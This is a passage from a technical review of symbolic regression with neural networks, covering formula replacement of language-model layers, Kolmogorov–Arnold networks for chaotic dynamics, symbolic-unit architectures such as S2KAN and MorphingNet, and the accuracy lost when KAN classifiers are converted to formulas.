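The layers inside a language model are much harder to turn into formulas. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each MLP layer takes 1,536 inputs and returns 1,536 outputs. The number of possible formulas grows combinatorially with the number of inputs, while each extra output only adds another search. Tan and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, to reduce the inputs to 32 and the outputs to eight, and then fitted eight formulas per layer. Even a short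 formula would be hard to interpret, since each of the 32 variables is a mixture of 1,536 others, so the aim was speed rather than readability.

They measured the loss of quality by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. In an earlier version of the paper, they replaced three evenly spaced layers out of 28. The model became 8.3% faster, but its perplexity rose by 3.14 from 10.62. Compressing the inputs and outputs while keeping the original MLPs alone raised perplexity by 3.11. In the current version, they replace the least sensitive layers first.

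| Layers replaced | Gain in speed | Rise in perplexity | Rise if the layers are skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.444 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 9.8% | 2.547 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 18.7% | 6.375 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 28.8% | 19.723 | 40.816 |

Skipping a layer is slightly faster than replacing it with formulas, so comparing the two shows what the formulas contribute. For a single layer, the formulas prevent only about a fifth of the damage from skipping it. They can also fail badly. In the model's second layer, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, while compression with formulas raised it by 1,982.

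Tan and colleagues say the versions with up to seven replaced layers offer some of the best combinations of speed and quality among models of similar size. Their table supports this only up to four replaced layers. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has the same perplexity as the version with five replaced layers (14.21) and is 14% faster. It is also faster and has lower perplexity than the versions with six and seven.

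Another option is to fit a formula only near one input of interest. SymTorch does this with a method called SLIME, which fits a formula to the network's outputs at nearby data points and at random points around them. On eight datasets, SLIME usually followed the network more closely than LIME, a standard method that fits a linear model, but LIME was a weak baseline. For a network that predicts Californian house prices, even SLIME's $R^2$ was negative at three of the five points tested, which means a constant would have matched the network better than the formula did.

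## Equations of motion: many models for the same dynamics

An equation of motion gives either the rate at which a system's state $x$ changes, $dx/dt=f(x)$, or its next state, $x_{n+1}=f(x_n)$. To learn one from data, researchers record a series of states and train a network to predict each rate of change or each next state from the current one. They can then make a forecast of any length by feeding the network's predictions back into it.

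In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, on average by a factor of $e^\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. If $\lambda=0.5$, an error of $10^{-6}$ grows to about 1 after 28 steps. Even the true law gives poor long-term forecasts if its constants are rounded. But many chaotic systems settle onto a limited set of states, called the attractor, and visit its parts with stable frequencies. Researchers therefore compare attractors and Lyapunov exponents as well as short forecasts. A model needs both checks, because its path can eventually run off to infinity even if its error at each step is small.

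### Two networks with the same attractor

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) is a common method for finding such equations. The user lists candidate terms, such as $x$, $y$, $x^2$ and $xy$. The program fits a coefficient to each term, sets the small coefficients to zero and refits the rest. The method suits the Lorenz equations, which have only seven terms.

Moradi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven model discovery with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, chose a system that does not suit SINDy. The Ikeda map describes a pulse of light in an optical cavity:

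$$\begin{aligned}x_{n+1}&=1+0.9\,(x_n\cos\varphi_n-y_n\sin\varphi_n),\\ y_{n+1}&=0.9\,(x_n\sin\varphi_n+y_n\cos\varphi_n),\end{aligned}\qquad \varphi_n=0.4-\frac{6}{1+x_n^2+y_n^2}.$$

This formula is short, but writing it as a sum of powers, or of sines and cosines, of $x$ and $y$ takes infinitely many terms. The obstacle is therefore the list of simple terms, and a search over nested formulas would avoid it.

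Two trained KANs, a [2,4,2] network with 16 curves and a [2,10,2] network with 40, reproduced the attractor and came close to its two Lyapunov exponents, although their forecasts left the true path after a few steps.

| | Larger exponent | Smaller exponent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values given as true | 0.5025 | −0.7263 | −0.2238 |
| [2,4,2] KAN | 0.5075 | −0.7182 | −0.2107 |
| [2,10,2] KAN | 0.5033 | −0.7311 | −0.2278 |

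Each step of the map turns every point about the origin by an angle that depends only on its distance from the origin, then shrinks the plane by a factor of 0.9 and shifts it. Areas therefore shrink by a factor of 0.81, so the exponents must add up to exactly $\ln 0.81$, or about $-0.2107$. The sum of the values given as true is off by 0.013, so the small differences in the table can't show which network is better.

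Moradi and colleagues suggest that infinitely many functions may produce the same dynamics. They compare this to shadowing, where a computed path of a chaotic system is wrong for its own starting point but stays close to the true path from a slightly different one. Two networks are thin evidence for such a general claim, but a simple example supports it. Suppose all the data come from a point that circles the origin at a distance of 1. The equations

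$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-y,\quad\frac{dy}{dt}=x\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{dx}{dt}=-y(x^2+y^2),\quad\frac{dy}{dt}=x(x^2+y^2)$$

fit equally well, because $x^2+y^2=1$ throughout. At a distance of 2, the second pair makes the point circle four times as fast. An attractor also leaves many states unvisited, and the data do not determine the law there.

Their other example is a chaotic food chain of plants $N$, herbivores $P$ and carnivores $Q$. In the true equations, herbivores eat plants at a rate proportional to $NP/(N+0.161)$. The [3,3] KAN cannot represent this term because it has no hidden nodes, so each output is just the sum of a curve in $N$, a curve in $P$ and a curve in $Q$. Yet they report that its attractor agrees with the true one. A reader who took the nine curves for the true equations would conclude that a given number of herbivores removes the same amount of plants whether plants are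 scarce or plentiful.

The exponents do show a problem. The largest is 0.0095 instead of 0.0053, and the most negative is −0.393 instead of −0.229. Moradi and colleagues call these values consistent and attribute the errors to calculating derivatives numerically, but the missing interaction could also be responsible.

They did not extract a formula from any of these networks. If they had, a matching attractor would have been good evidence that the formula describes the long-run behaviour, but weak evidence that it is the system's true equation of motion. Paths that start far from the attractor would be a better test, since they show how the system changes in states it never visits once it has settled onto the attractor.

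### KANDy and its inputs

Slote, Fish and Bollt (2026), in *KANDy*, do aim for equations. Their network has no hidden layers. The user supplies a list of quantities $\theta_k$, such as $x$, $y$ and $xy$, and the network learns one curve for each quantity in each equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_k\psi_{ik}(\theta_k).$$

If every curve is a straight line through the origin, the equation is the kind SINDy fits. KANDy also allows curves that bend. Training penalises errors in the rates of change and in short forecasts. The software then matches each curve to a named function, favouring simple ones, and deletes any curve that no function fits well enough.

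Slote and colleagues gave up hidden layers because ordinary KANs have trouble with products. They prove that three hidden nodes that each square a weighted sum of $x$, $y$ and $z$ cannot produce both $xy$ and $xz$, which the Lorenz equations need. The proof is correct, but four nodes are enough. A [3,4,3] KAN whose hidden nodes compute $x+y$, $x-y$, $x+z$ and $x-z$ can represent all three Lorenz equations exactly, although training might not find that solution.

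KANDy recovered every constant in the Hénon map, $x_{n+1}=1-1.4x_n^2+y_n$ and $y_{n+1}=0.3x_n$, which has no products of different variables. The table shows four harder systems. In it, $u$ is the height of a wave, and subscripts on $u$ again denote derivatives.

| System | Inputs supplied | True equation | Recovered equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | $x$, $y$, $z$, $xy$, $xz$, $yz$ | $\dot x=-10x+10y$ | $\dot x=-8.855x+9.646y$ |
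| | | $\dot y=28x-xz-y$ | $\dot y=27.378x-0.972xz-0.7y+0.178$ |
| | | $\dot z=xy-2.667z$ | $\dot z=1.0xy-2.702z+0.859$ |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (chaotic waves) | $u$, its derivatives, powers and products | $u_t=-uu_x-u_{xx}-u_{xxxx}$ | $u_t=-0.839uu_x-0.459u_{xx}-1.179u_{xxxx}-0.002$ |
| Burgers (a wave that forms a shock) | $u$, $u_x$, $uu_x$, $u_{xx}$ | $u_t=-uu_x$ | $u_t=-1.084uu_x-0.026$ |
| Ikeda, first equation | $x\cos\varphi$, $y\cos\varphi$, $x\sin\varphi$, $y\sin\varphi$ | $1+0.9x\cos\varphi-0.9y\sin\varphi$ | $1.0001+0.9x\cos\varphi-0.9y\sin\varphi$ |

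The equations recovered for the Lorenz system have all seven true terms and no false products, whereas Tan and colleagues' formulas for the same system contained third-order terms. But the coefficient of $y$ in the second equation is 30% off, and there are two constants that don't belong. One of them, 0.178, breaks a symmetry of the true equations, which stay the same if $x$ and $y$ both change sign. The long-run behaviour changes too. The Lyapunov exponents sum to −12.3 under the recovered equations and −13.7 under the true ones, so a small cloud of states shrinks in volume more slowly.

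For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, Slote and colleagues suggest that the coefficients may differ from 1 because of different units. This is a weak defence, because any three positive coefficients become 1 in suitable units of length, time and height. They generated the data, so they could have compared the coefficients in the units they used.

The KANDy paper compares KANDy with other methods on the Burgers equation. Ordinary least squares gave a main coefficient of −1.083, almost the same as KANDy's, but kept four small extra terms. A version of SINDy for partial differential equations returned only $12.272u_x$, which is completely wrong. The paper attributes this to the way the SINDy software estimates slopes near the shock, whereas KANDy used slope estimates designed for shocks. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that the KAN itself was better.

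For the Ikeda map, Slote and colleagues calculated $\varphi$ and all four products beforehand, and according to their description even the factor 0.9 was part of the inputs. That left only a few constants to find. SINDy or ordinary linear regression could find these as well, although the paper presents the map as a case that defeats sparse regression.

The same experiment shows why long forecasts are a poor test of a formula. The typical error after one step was about 0.0002. Errors in the Ikeda map grow fast enough to turn that into an error of about 1 within 17 steps, so the reported error of 0.88 over 400 steps is no reason to doubt the formula.

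### Naming a family is not recovering an equation

In *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics*, Karn and Kumar (2026) trained KANs on rules for how a complex number $z=x+iy$ changes. The rules are holomorphic, meaning that they have a complex derivative, so their real part $u$ and imaginary part $v$ must satisfy the Cauchy–Riemann equations, $u_x=v_y$ and $u_y=-v_x$. Training penalised the network for violating these equations.

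They trained a [2,5,2] KAN on each rule, fitted eight functions to each of the network's 20 curves, and used the dominant functions to name the rule's family. They named all six families correctly. The fits had an $R^2$ of 0.988 for $z^2+c$, 0.925 for $z^3+c$, 0.989 for both $e^z+c$ and $\cos z+c$, 0.955 for $\sin z+c$ and 0.905 for $ze^z+c$.

They do not print a full equation for any of the six. For $z^2+c$, with $c=-0.4+0.6i$, it would be

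$$u=x^2-y^2-0.4,\qquad v=2xy+0.6.$$

The label they report, "Polynomial ($x^2$)", omits the minus sign before $y^2$, the product $2xy$ and both constants, and it would describe $u=x^2+y^2$ equally well.

An $R^2$ of 0.988 is also too low to establish that a curve is a parabola. Over the training range of −2 to 2, a function of the form $a+b\cos x$ can fit an exact parabola with an $R^2$ of 0.991. The parabola in the toy example had an $R^2$ of 0.9999997.

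The prediction errors also suggest that the network had not learned the law. The true rule satisfies the Cauchy–Riemann equations, so a network that had learned it could satisfy a stronger penalty without losing accuracy. But when Karn and Kumar increased the weight of the penalty from 0.01 to 1, the mean squared error for $z^2+c$ rose from 0.016 to 0.168.

The missing constant matters because it determines the long-run behaviour. They also used the network to draw a Julia set, the boundary between starting points that stay bounded under repeated steps and those that escape. It agreed with their reference boundary to 95.5%. At each step they added the predicted change to $z$, and they say that this gives the standard map $z^2+c$. In fact it gives $z^2+z+c$. With $w=z+\frac12$, that map becomes

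$$w\mapsto w^2+c+\tfrac14,$$

so its constant is $-0.15+0.6i$ instead of $-0.4+0.6i$, and its Julia set is different. Both maps belong to the quadratic family, so the family name could not have revealed the slip.

The count of six out of six also leaves out a seventh system, $z+1/z$, which the network fitted poorly ($R^2 = 0.333$). The paper says the procedure correctly identified the dominant curves as polynomial, but $1/z$ is not a polynomial and was not in the function library. All the results come from one seed and one value of $c$.

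### When a fixed list works better

Given clean data and a list of terms up to second order, SINDy could recover all of $z^2+c$, including the constants. Free curves are more useful when the law contains a function the user did not think to list.

Slote and Fish (2026), in *Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Dynamics*, tested such a case, the sine-Gordon equation $u_{tt}=u_{xx}-\sin u$. A fifth-degree polynomial can imitate the sine between −π and π with a typical error of only 0.004, so they simulated a collision of two waves in which $u$ ranges from −2π to 2π. Over that range the error is 0.22. Their network had free curves for $u$, $u_{xx}$ and three irrelevant derivatives. The rival was weak-form SINDy, which avoids differentiating the noisy data directly. At 5% noise the results were:

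| Method | Right-hand side |
|---|---|
| True equation | $-\sin u+u_{xx}$ |
| Weak-form SINDy, with $\sin u$ on the list | $-0.998\sin u+1.007u_{xx}-0.012u$ |
| KAN with free curves | $-0.790\sin u+0.879u_{xx}$ |

When SINDy's list of candidate terms contained only polynomials, it never found the right terms, even without noise. When the list included the sine, SINDy had the more accurate coefficients at every noise level.

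Slote and Fish emphasise that the KAN selected exactly the right terms on all five seeds up to 7.5% noise, while SINDy with the sine did so on only two of five at 5%. But the false term in the table is barely above their cutoff of 0.01. The KAN's free curve in $u$ could also contain a small linear part, which would not count as a separate term. The KAN's weakened sine matters more for predictions, since it changes the force by up to 0.21, while the false term changes it by at most 0.08.

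More noise can change which method is more accurate. For the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, the coefficient of $uu_x$ should be −6. At 1% noise, SINDy found −5.9 and the KAN found −4.2. At 10% noise, both were far off, but the KAN's −2.6 was closer than SINDy's −0.7.

*SINDy-KANs* (2026) combines the approaches by applying sparse regression to each curve of a KAN. Slote and Fish ran their own version on the sine-Gordon data, but it did not recover the exact set of terms.

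SINDy seems the better choice when the user can list the terms and the data are fairly clean. A single layer of free curves is worth trying when the law is a sum of one-variable functions and at least one of them is unknown. With this layer, the user still has to supply any product of variables, such as $uu_x$.

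## Networks whose building blocks are symbols

Most of the formulas so far came from matching learned curves to named functions after training, which can pick the wrong function even when the curve is accurate. Another option is to build the network from named functions. Georg Martius and Christoph Lampert did this in 2016 with the equation learner (EQL). It has the layout of an MLP, but its nodes don't all compute the same function. Sine units take the sine of a weighted sum, identity units pass the sum on unchanged, and product units multiply two sums. For $x_2\sin(3x_1)$, a sine unit in the first layer receives $3x_1$, an identity unit passes on $x_2$, and a product unit in the second layer multiplies the results. A penalty pushes the other weights towards zero, so that the remaining connections give the formula. In 2018 Subham Sahoo, Lampert and Martius added division units, which return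 zero when the denominator is too small.

Newer designs let training choose the functions. Gradient descent works by small changes, and no small change turns a sine into an exponential, so these designs start with a mixture of functions and gradually narrow it. Gated matching pursuit, which did poorly in the stability tests, also works this way.

### A gate for every term

In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, James Bagrow and Josh Bongard give every edge of a KAN a sum of candidate terms:

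$$\phi(x)=\sum_m z_m c_m\psi_m(x)+z_s\,\text{spline}(x).$$

The $\psi_m$ are named functions such as $x^2$ and $\log x$, usually with sines and cosines of several frequencies. Each has a learned coefficient $c_m$ and a gate $z_m$ that ends up as 0 or 1. The spline has one gate for the whole curve, and several terms can remain on the same edge. The researchers call the network S2KAN.

Behind each gate is an adjustable number $\alpha$. At every training step the program combines $\alpha$ with a random number, stretches the result slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and clips it. The gate can then be exactly 0 or exactly 1, yet $\alpha$ still changes smoothly. The probability that the gate is not zero is

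$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+1.6)}}.$$

Named functions start with $\alpha$ near 0, so $p$ is about 0.83. After training, the program keeps the terms with $p>\frac12$.

How many survive depends on the quantity that training minimises,

$$\tfrac12\ln(\text{MSE})+\beta\,\frac{k\ln n}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $k$ is the expected number of parameters in the open terms and $\beta$ is usually 1. A named function counts as one parameter and a spline as 15. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and its errors. With 800 examples, a named function has to lower the mean squared error by about 0.8% to be worth keeping, and a spline has to lower it by about 12%.

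### One edge with three candidates

Suppose an edge should learn $e^x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and its candidate functions are $\sin x$, $x^2$ and $e^x$, plus a constant. The first few hundred rounds of training have no penalty. All three functions rise over this range, so the edge uses all three to fit $e^x$.

Then the penalty starts. If the coefficient of the exponential grows towards 1, the sine and the square are no longer needed, so the penalty lowers their $\alpha$ until $p$ drops below one half, and the edge becomes $e^x$.

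It can also go wrong. The expression

$$1.01+0.80\sin x+1.02x^2$$

is never more than about 0.015 away from $e^x$ on this range. If the sine and the square have taken over most of the work by the time the penalty starts, the exponential's gate can close at almost no cost. With measurement noise of 0.1, the mean squared error rises by only 0.8%. Once the gate is almost always zero, the data hardly affect the exponential's coefficient any more, so little can bring it back. The edge keeps two wrong functions, although the exponential alone would fit better and have a smaller penalty. At $x=3$ they give 10.3 instead of 20.1.

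The penalty can also remove a true term. With the same noise and 800 examples, it favours dropping any term whose own contribution varies by less than about 0.009.

### Smaller networks

In the October 2026 revision of their paper, the S2KAN researchers compare S2KAN with an ordinary KAN on four sets of measurements. They measure symbolic fidelity, the share of a network's active curves that a short expression can match closely. In the table, a curve counts if a sum of at most two shifted and stretched functions (lines, squares or sines) fits it with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9999. All values are medians over 30 runs, with the KAN first and S2KAN second.

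| Prediction task | $R^2$ on test data | Active curves | Parameters | Symbolic fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from a wing section | 0.911 / 0.912 | 30 / 26 | 450 / 104 | 27% / 50% |
| Strength of concrete | 0.915 / 0.894 | 448 / 61 | 6,720 / 76 | 3% / 85% |
| Output of a power plant | 0.932 / 0.937 | 25 / 16 | 375 / 37 | 0% / 64% |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 0.696 / 0.682 | 30 / 16 | 450 / 61 | 0% / 39% |

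The reduction in size is impressive for such small losses in accuracy. The fidelity scores are harder to judge because the functions used for scoring are also in S2KAN's dictionary, which the researchers acknowledge can favour it. A concrete formula made of 61 curves would still be far too long to read, even if each curve is readable on its own.

Symbolic fidelity also differs from exact recovery, which the paper does not measure. Its tests on ten Nguyen formulas give some indication of exact recovery. A single edge can represent one of these formulas, $x^3+x^2+x$, with three terms from the dictionary, but the median S2KAN had about 20 parameters on that edge. Only 17 named terms were available, so the spline's gate cannot have closed completely in most runs. The median error was 0.0008, far above rounding level. The logarithm in the objective is one likely reason for the extra parameters.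 Without noise, it makes even a tiny error worth reducing further, so superfluous terms can remain if they reduce the error.

A network with no hidden layer cannot fit the product $2\sin x\cos y$. In all ten runs, the network closed every gate and predicted a constant. These useless networks still had a symbolic fidelity of 100%, by convention.

### When no symbol fits

S2KAN includes a spline for curves that the dictionary cannot express. The researchers tested it on $\sin(x)/x$, using a network that multiplies two curves. With $1/x$ in the dictionary, S2KAN learned a sine and a reciprocal. An ordinary KAN was also accurate, but neither of its curves resembled a simple function. When the researchers removed $1/x$ from the dictionary, S2KAN's spline learned the reciprocal almost exactly in three of five runs, which the ordinary KAN's splines never did. Having the sine available probably helped,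 because once one factor is a sine, the other has to be $1/x$.

The spline fallback added little on real data. S2KAN trained without splines had about 3% higher error on the wing and superconductor data, but roughly a third fewer parameters. On the other two datasets, every full S2KAN had closed its splines anyway. A strong penalty can suppress a spline that the network needs.

### Learning the depth as well

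On another Nguyen formula, $\sin(x^2)\cos x-1$, S2KAN's fit depended on the network's shape. Its median $R^2$ was 1.0000 with a single edge, 0.95 with a hidden layer of three nodes, and 0.80 with an added multiplication node. The ordinary KAN fitted the formula well in all three shapes. This dependence is a problem for S2KAN because a user who doesn't know the formula can't know the right depth.

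Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, therefore let training choose the depth. This time the edges carry only splines, and each gate removes a whole edge. After every layer, they add an exit that can serve as the network's output. They also add forward connections that carry the inputs and all earlier results to every later layer. Training learns a probability for each exit. At the end, the program keeps the most probable exit and drops the layers after it. The penalty counts each edge in proportion to the probability that the network uses it, so removing edges and moving to an earlier exit both reduce the penalty.

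They tried every combination of the three features. With edge gates alone, the networks shrank but became less accurate than an ordinary KAN on all ten Nguyen formulas. Adding exits or forward connections generally made them smaller and more accurate. For $\sin(x+y^2)$, edge gates alone produced curves close to $x$ and $y^2$ but spread the sine over two layers. With either addition, the network learned a suitable depth. For the Ikeda map, gates and exits together reduced 48 edges to 16 without reducing accuracy. On the concrete data, a network with all three features had 64 edges instead of 351 and a slightly lower error (4.87 against 4.91 MPa).

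This seems a useful complement to S2KAN, since many edges in a network with unnecessary layers have no simple function to find. But the curves here are still splines that someone has to match to formulas afterwards, and Bagrow and Bongard leave the link with symbolic regression to future work.

### One function per unit

S2KAN allows several terms on an edge. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-KAN*, allow only one function per unit. Each unit first forms several weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, three in their experiments, and applies a mixture of library functions to each sum. The weight of function $p$ in the mixture is

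$$\alpha_p=\frac{e^{(g_p+\epsilon_p)/\tau}}{\sum_q e^{(g_q+\epsilon_q)/\tau}},$$

where $g_p$ is a learned score, $\epsilon_p$ is random noise and $\tau$ is called the temperature. Leaving out the noise, suppose that sine, square and exponential have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. At $\tau=1$ their weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so training can still improve all three. At $\tau=0.1$ the sine has a weight of 0.993.

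Training lowers the temperature step by step and applies an entropy penalty, both of which favour a single function. The program then fixes the function with the highest score, keeps whichever of the unit's three sums has the mixture most concentrated on one function, and refits the remaining constants. That sum may not fit best, because a mixture can concentrate on the wrong function.

On the simplest test, $x^2$, the method kept one linear unit followed by one square, with a relative error of about $10^{-5}$. The second test was

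$$\frac{\sin(3x)}{1+x^2}+0.4\cos(5x),$$

and the network selected sines, a cosine, a square and the function $1/(1+x^2)$. Faroughi and colleagues say that these reflect key components of the target. The names are right, but in the target the last function acts on $x$, while in the network it acts on a weighted sum of two sines. The relative error of 0.8% also suggests an approximation, not the formula.

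Their larger tests have the same problem. In one, the network had to find the solution of a differential equation and an unknown coefficient in it from the equation and 100 measurements. The solution was $\sin^3(6x)$. Over the range from −4 to 4, Symbolic-KAN had a relative error of 0.9%, against 21% for a KAN built from polynomials and 22% for an MLP. It also estimated the coefficient as 0.6985, close to the true 0.7. These are good numerical results. The exact solution, however, is within reach of just two sine units, because

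$$\sin^3(6x)=\tfrac34\sin(6x)-\tfrac14\sin(18x).$$

Because the researchers had switched off the removal of units, the trained network instead nested 24 units in four layers, most of them sines and cosines. The researchers read too much into the prevalence of these functions when they take it as a sign that the method uncovers the correct representation. The library had only five functions, and the network did not use the sines in the way the solution does.

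For an oscillator, they assumed the form of the equation and estimated three coefficients. With data up to $t=20$, they obtained 1.0000, 0.0099 and 0.9998; the true values are 1, 0.01 and 1. This shows that they could estimate the parameters accurately, but it doesn't test whether they could discover the equation. They report no rate of exact recovery for any of the tests.

### When the network is the formula

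Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, do without a library during training. Each unit applies a function of adjustable shape to a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs, and other nodes multiply. One kind of unit computes a ratio of polynomials,

$$\frac{P(z)}{1+Q(z)^2},$$

whose denominator can never be zero. The other kind is, in its simplest form,

$$\frac{e^{qz}-1}{q},\qquad q=\alpha+i\omega.$$

With $\omega=0$ this is an exponential, with $\alpha=0$ its real part is $\sin(\omega z)/\omega$, and when both are nonzero it is a growing or damped oscillation. A small change in $\omega$ can therefore turn a unit from an exponential into a damped oscillation without swapping one function for another. A further parameter adds power laws and logarithms.

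Gao and colleagues say that their trained network is already a formula, so writing it out loses no accuracy. In their tests, by contrast, replacing a KAN's splines with named functions tripled its error. But the formulas from their trained networks are long, and one had 519 constants.

A second stage shortens these formulas. The program tries to replace a unit with a named function from a library, merge similar terms or delete one. After each change it refits all the constants, and it keeps the change only if the error of the whole formula stays within a limit set at the start. This is still symbolification after training, but the program judges each replacement by its effect on the whole formula. The formula with 519 constants became $0.796\,e^{z_2}\sin z_1$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are weighted sums of a few of the 50 inputs.

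The test of exact recovery used 48 datasets created from four families of formulas. Where the library contained the necessary functions, the second stage returned the generating formula in 96 of 104 cases. These cases come from only 36 datasets, with several trained networks for each. The targets also suited the method. One family, $(a+bu)/(1+cv^2)$, has the same form of denominator as the first kind of unit, and all 36 of its cases succeeded. Across all four families, the recovered formulas had a median of 7 operations and 10 constants, compared with 16 of each for the genetic program Operon.

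For the 130 physics problems in SRBench, Gao and colleagues report accuracy rather than exact recovery of the formulas. Without noise, MorphingNet reached an $R^2$ above 0.999 on 97% of the problems, compared with 88% for the best published method. At the highest noise level, the figures were 70% for MorphingNet and 68% for Operon, a difference smaller than the variation between their test runs.

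They also compared several kinds of program on eight further problems. The table gives the median error, relative to the spread of the data, and the median length of the formula without noise. Brush is another genetic program. The MorphingNet formulas come from the ratio units, before shortening.

| Program | Error without noise | Error with noise | Operations / constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphingNet | 0.0000079 | 0.0040 | 30 / 130 |
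| Brush | 0.000039 | 0.0065 | 20 / 17 |
| Operon | 0.000097 | 0.0055 | 13 / 16 |
| PySR | 0.0024 | 0.0091 | 20 / 13 |
| KAN, splines | 0.0049 | 0.0082 | – |
| EQL | 0.0095 | 0.024 | 31 / 46 |
| KAN, formula | 0.015 | 0.017 | 33 / 34 |

The EQL does better than the KAN's formula without noise but not with it, so fixing the functions in advance does not guarantee a better result. Training may explain part of the difference between MorphingNet and the EQL. The EQL uses ordinary gradient descent with a penalty on the weights, which Gao and colleagues point out leaves many weights small but not zero. They use a second-order method that sets unneeded weights exactly to zero and fits the others very precisely. This method is practical because their networks have at most about two thousand parameters. On a million examples, a run took about five minutes on graphics processors, while Operon needed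 a median of 11.8 hours on an ordinary processor.

### The price of using symbols

Choosing symbols during training makes training harder. S2KAN took about 1.6 times as long to train as a KAN on the four sets of measurements. Functions such as the logarithm and square root must also be modified, because they fail if they receive a negative number during training. S2KAN replaces $\sqrt x$ with $\sqrt{\max(x,10^{-8})}$, which is flat for all negative inputs, so an edge labelled as a square root may not behave like one everywhere.

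Choosing the strength of the penalty is another difficulty. On the chaotic food chain from the last section, the standard setting cut the parameters from 405 to 88. But the one-step error rose more than fivefold, and the median of the largest Lyapunov exponent fell to about zero, against a true value of 0.0081, so a typical network was no longer chaotic. With a penalty one tenth as strong, the median was 0.0066, about the same as for an ordinary KAN, though the exponent still varied between seeds.

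The choice of library matters whether the library is introduced before or after training. For the Ikeda map, the S2KAN library included $1/(1+x^2)$ because the true equations contain a similar expression. S2KAN was then more accurate than a KAN with less than half the parameters, but even with this hint the median network kept 13 splines. One family of MorphingNet's test formulas used a Bessel function and the error function, neither of which was in its library, and MorphingNet recovered none of the 34 cases exactly. Its substitutes were still accurate to better than one part in a million.

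A function in the library can also take the place of the right one. In five of MorphingNet's failures, the final formula contained a hyperbolic tangent where the true law had an exponential. The two are easy to confuse, because

$$1+\tanh z=\frac{2e^{2z}}{1+e^{2z}},$$

which is almost exactly $2e^{2z}$ when $z$ is well below zero. The errors were between $2\times10^{-7}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$, so only very precise data could reveal the mistake.

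With real measurements, there may be no right function to find. Concrete generally gets stronger with age, but when the mixture was held fixed, S2KAN predicted a loss of strength with age for 8.8% of recipes, compared with 63.5% for the ordinary KAN. The researchers caution that the two also had different training objectives, so the symbols may not account for the whole difference. In one network they examined, the main contribution to the effect of age combined a straight line in the logarithm of age with two sine or cosine terms. Curing is not periodic, and these terms are there only because they bend the right way between day 3 and day 365. They could bend back at later ages. If the network had used a spline instead, it would at least have been obvious that it had not identified a function.

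## Classification tasks: what is lost when a network becomes a formula

Most practical classification tasks, such as separating edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, have no known law that researchers can compare with an extracted formula, as they could for the mobility edges. They can still check whether the formula classifies as well as the network it came from.

A classifier picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, as in the localisation examples, the sign of a single score determines the class. A formula's scores can therefore differ from the network's at every input and still give the same classes, so accuracy is a weak test of how closely the formula matches the network.

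### Four classifiers before and after conversion

In *Exploring the Limitations of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Classification*, Tran, Le and colleagues (2024) trained KANs on four datasets and then replaced the networks' curves with named functions. One dataset, Moons, consists of artificial points on two interlocking half-circles. The others describe wines, seven kinds of dry bean, and mushrooms.

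| Dataset | Shape of the KAN | Edge functions | Accuracy of the KAN | Accuracy of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | [2,2,1] | 6 | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Dry Bean | [16,2,7] | 46 | 92.4% | 91.9% |
| Wine | [13,4,3] | 64 | 98.4% | 97.3% |
| Mushroom | [8,24,2] | 240 | 99.4% | 55.8% |

Converting the network to a formula reduced accuracy only slightly on three datasets. The wine data contain only 213 samples, some of them synthetic, so a loss of 1.1 points means at most two or three more errors. On the mushroom data, the network was almost always right, but the formula is little better than random guessing.

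Tran and colleagues explain that single named functions rarely fit the curves learned from real data, and that the errors accumulate across the network. The table is consistent with this, since the loss rises with the number of edge functions, but four networks are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of the data. They also don't say whether they retrained the constants after replacing the curves with named functions, which might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

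A later result confirms that conversion can be nearly harmless. Almodóvar, Apellániz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Clinical Classification with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, predicted heart disease from survey answers with a model that gives each input its own small KAN and adds up the results. Its accuracy was 82.4% with splines and 82.5% as a formula. Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 9.4% of the respondents had heart disease, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90.6% of the time. A better measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random person with the disease a higher score than a random person without it. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.914 to 0.911.

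This does not overturn the mushroom result, because the heart formula has only ten terms and a constant. Outside classification, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Transistor Compact Modeling* (2025) reports a substantial loss of accuracy after conversion and gives the same reason, that basic functions rarely fit the splines. One of its formulas, for the charge in a transistor, omits one of the two input voltages.

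### Why a sum is readable

The heart formula gives the score

$$\begin{aligned}l={}&0.51\,\text{DiffWalk}+0.49\,\text{HighChol}+1.4\,\text{Sex}+0.21\,\text{Smoker}+0.82\,\text{Stroke}\\&+1.14\sin(0.79\,\text{Age}+0.6)-1.08\sin(0.8\,\text{Age}-2.60)\\&+0.13\cos(1.43\,\text{PhysHlth}-7.44)+1.17\tanh(0.63\,\text{GenHlth}+0.91)\\&+0.74\tanh(0.71\,\text{GenHlth}+0.86)-4.27,\end{aligned}$$

and a sigmoid turns it into a probability. Being male adds 1.4 to the score, whatever the other answers are, and so multiplies the predicted odds by $e^{1.4}$, or about 4. Smoking multiplies them by 1.2.

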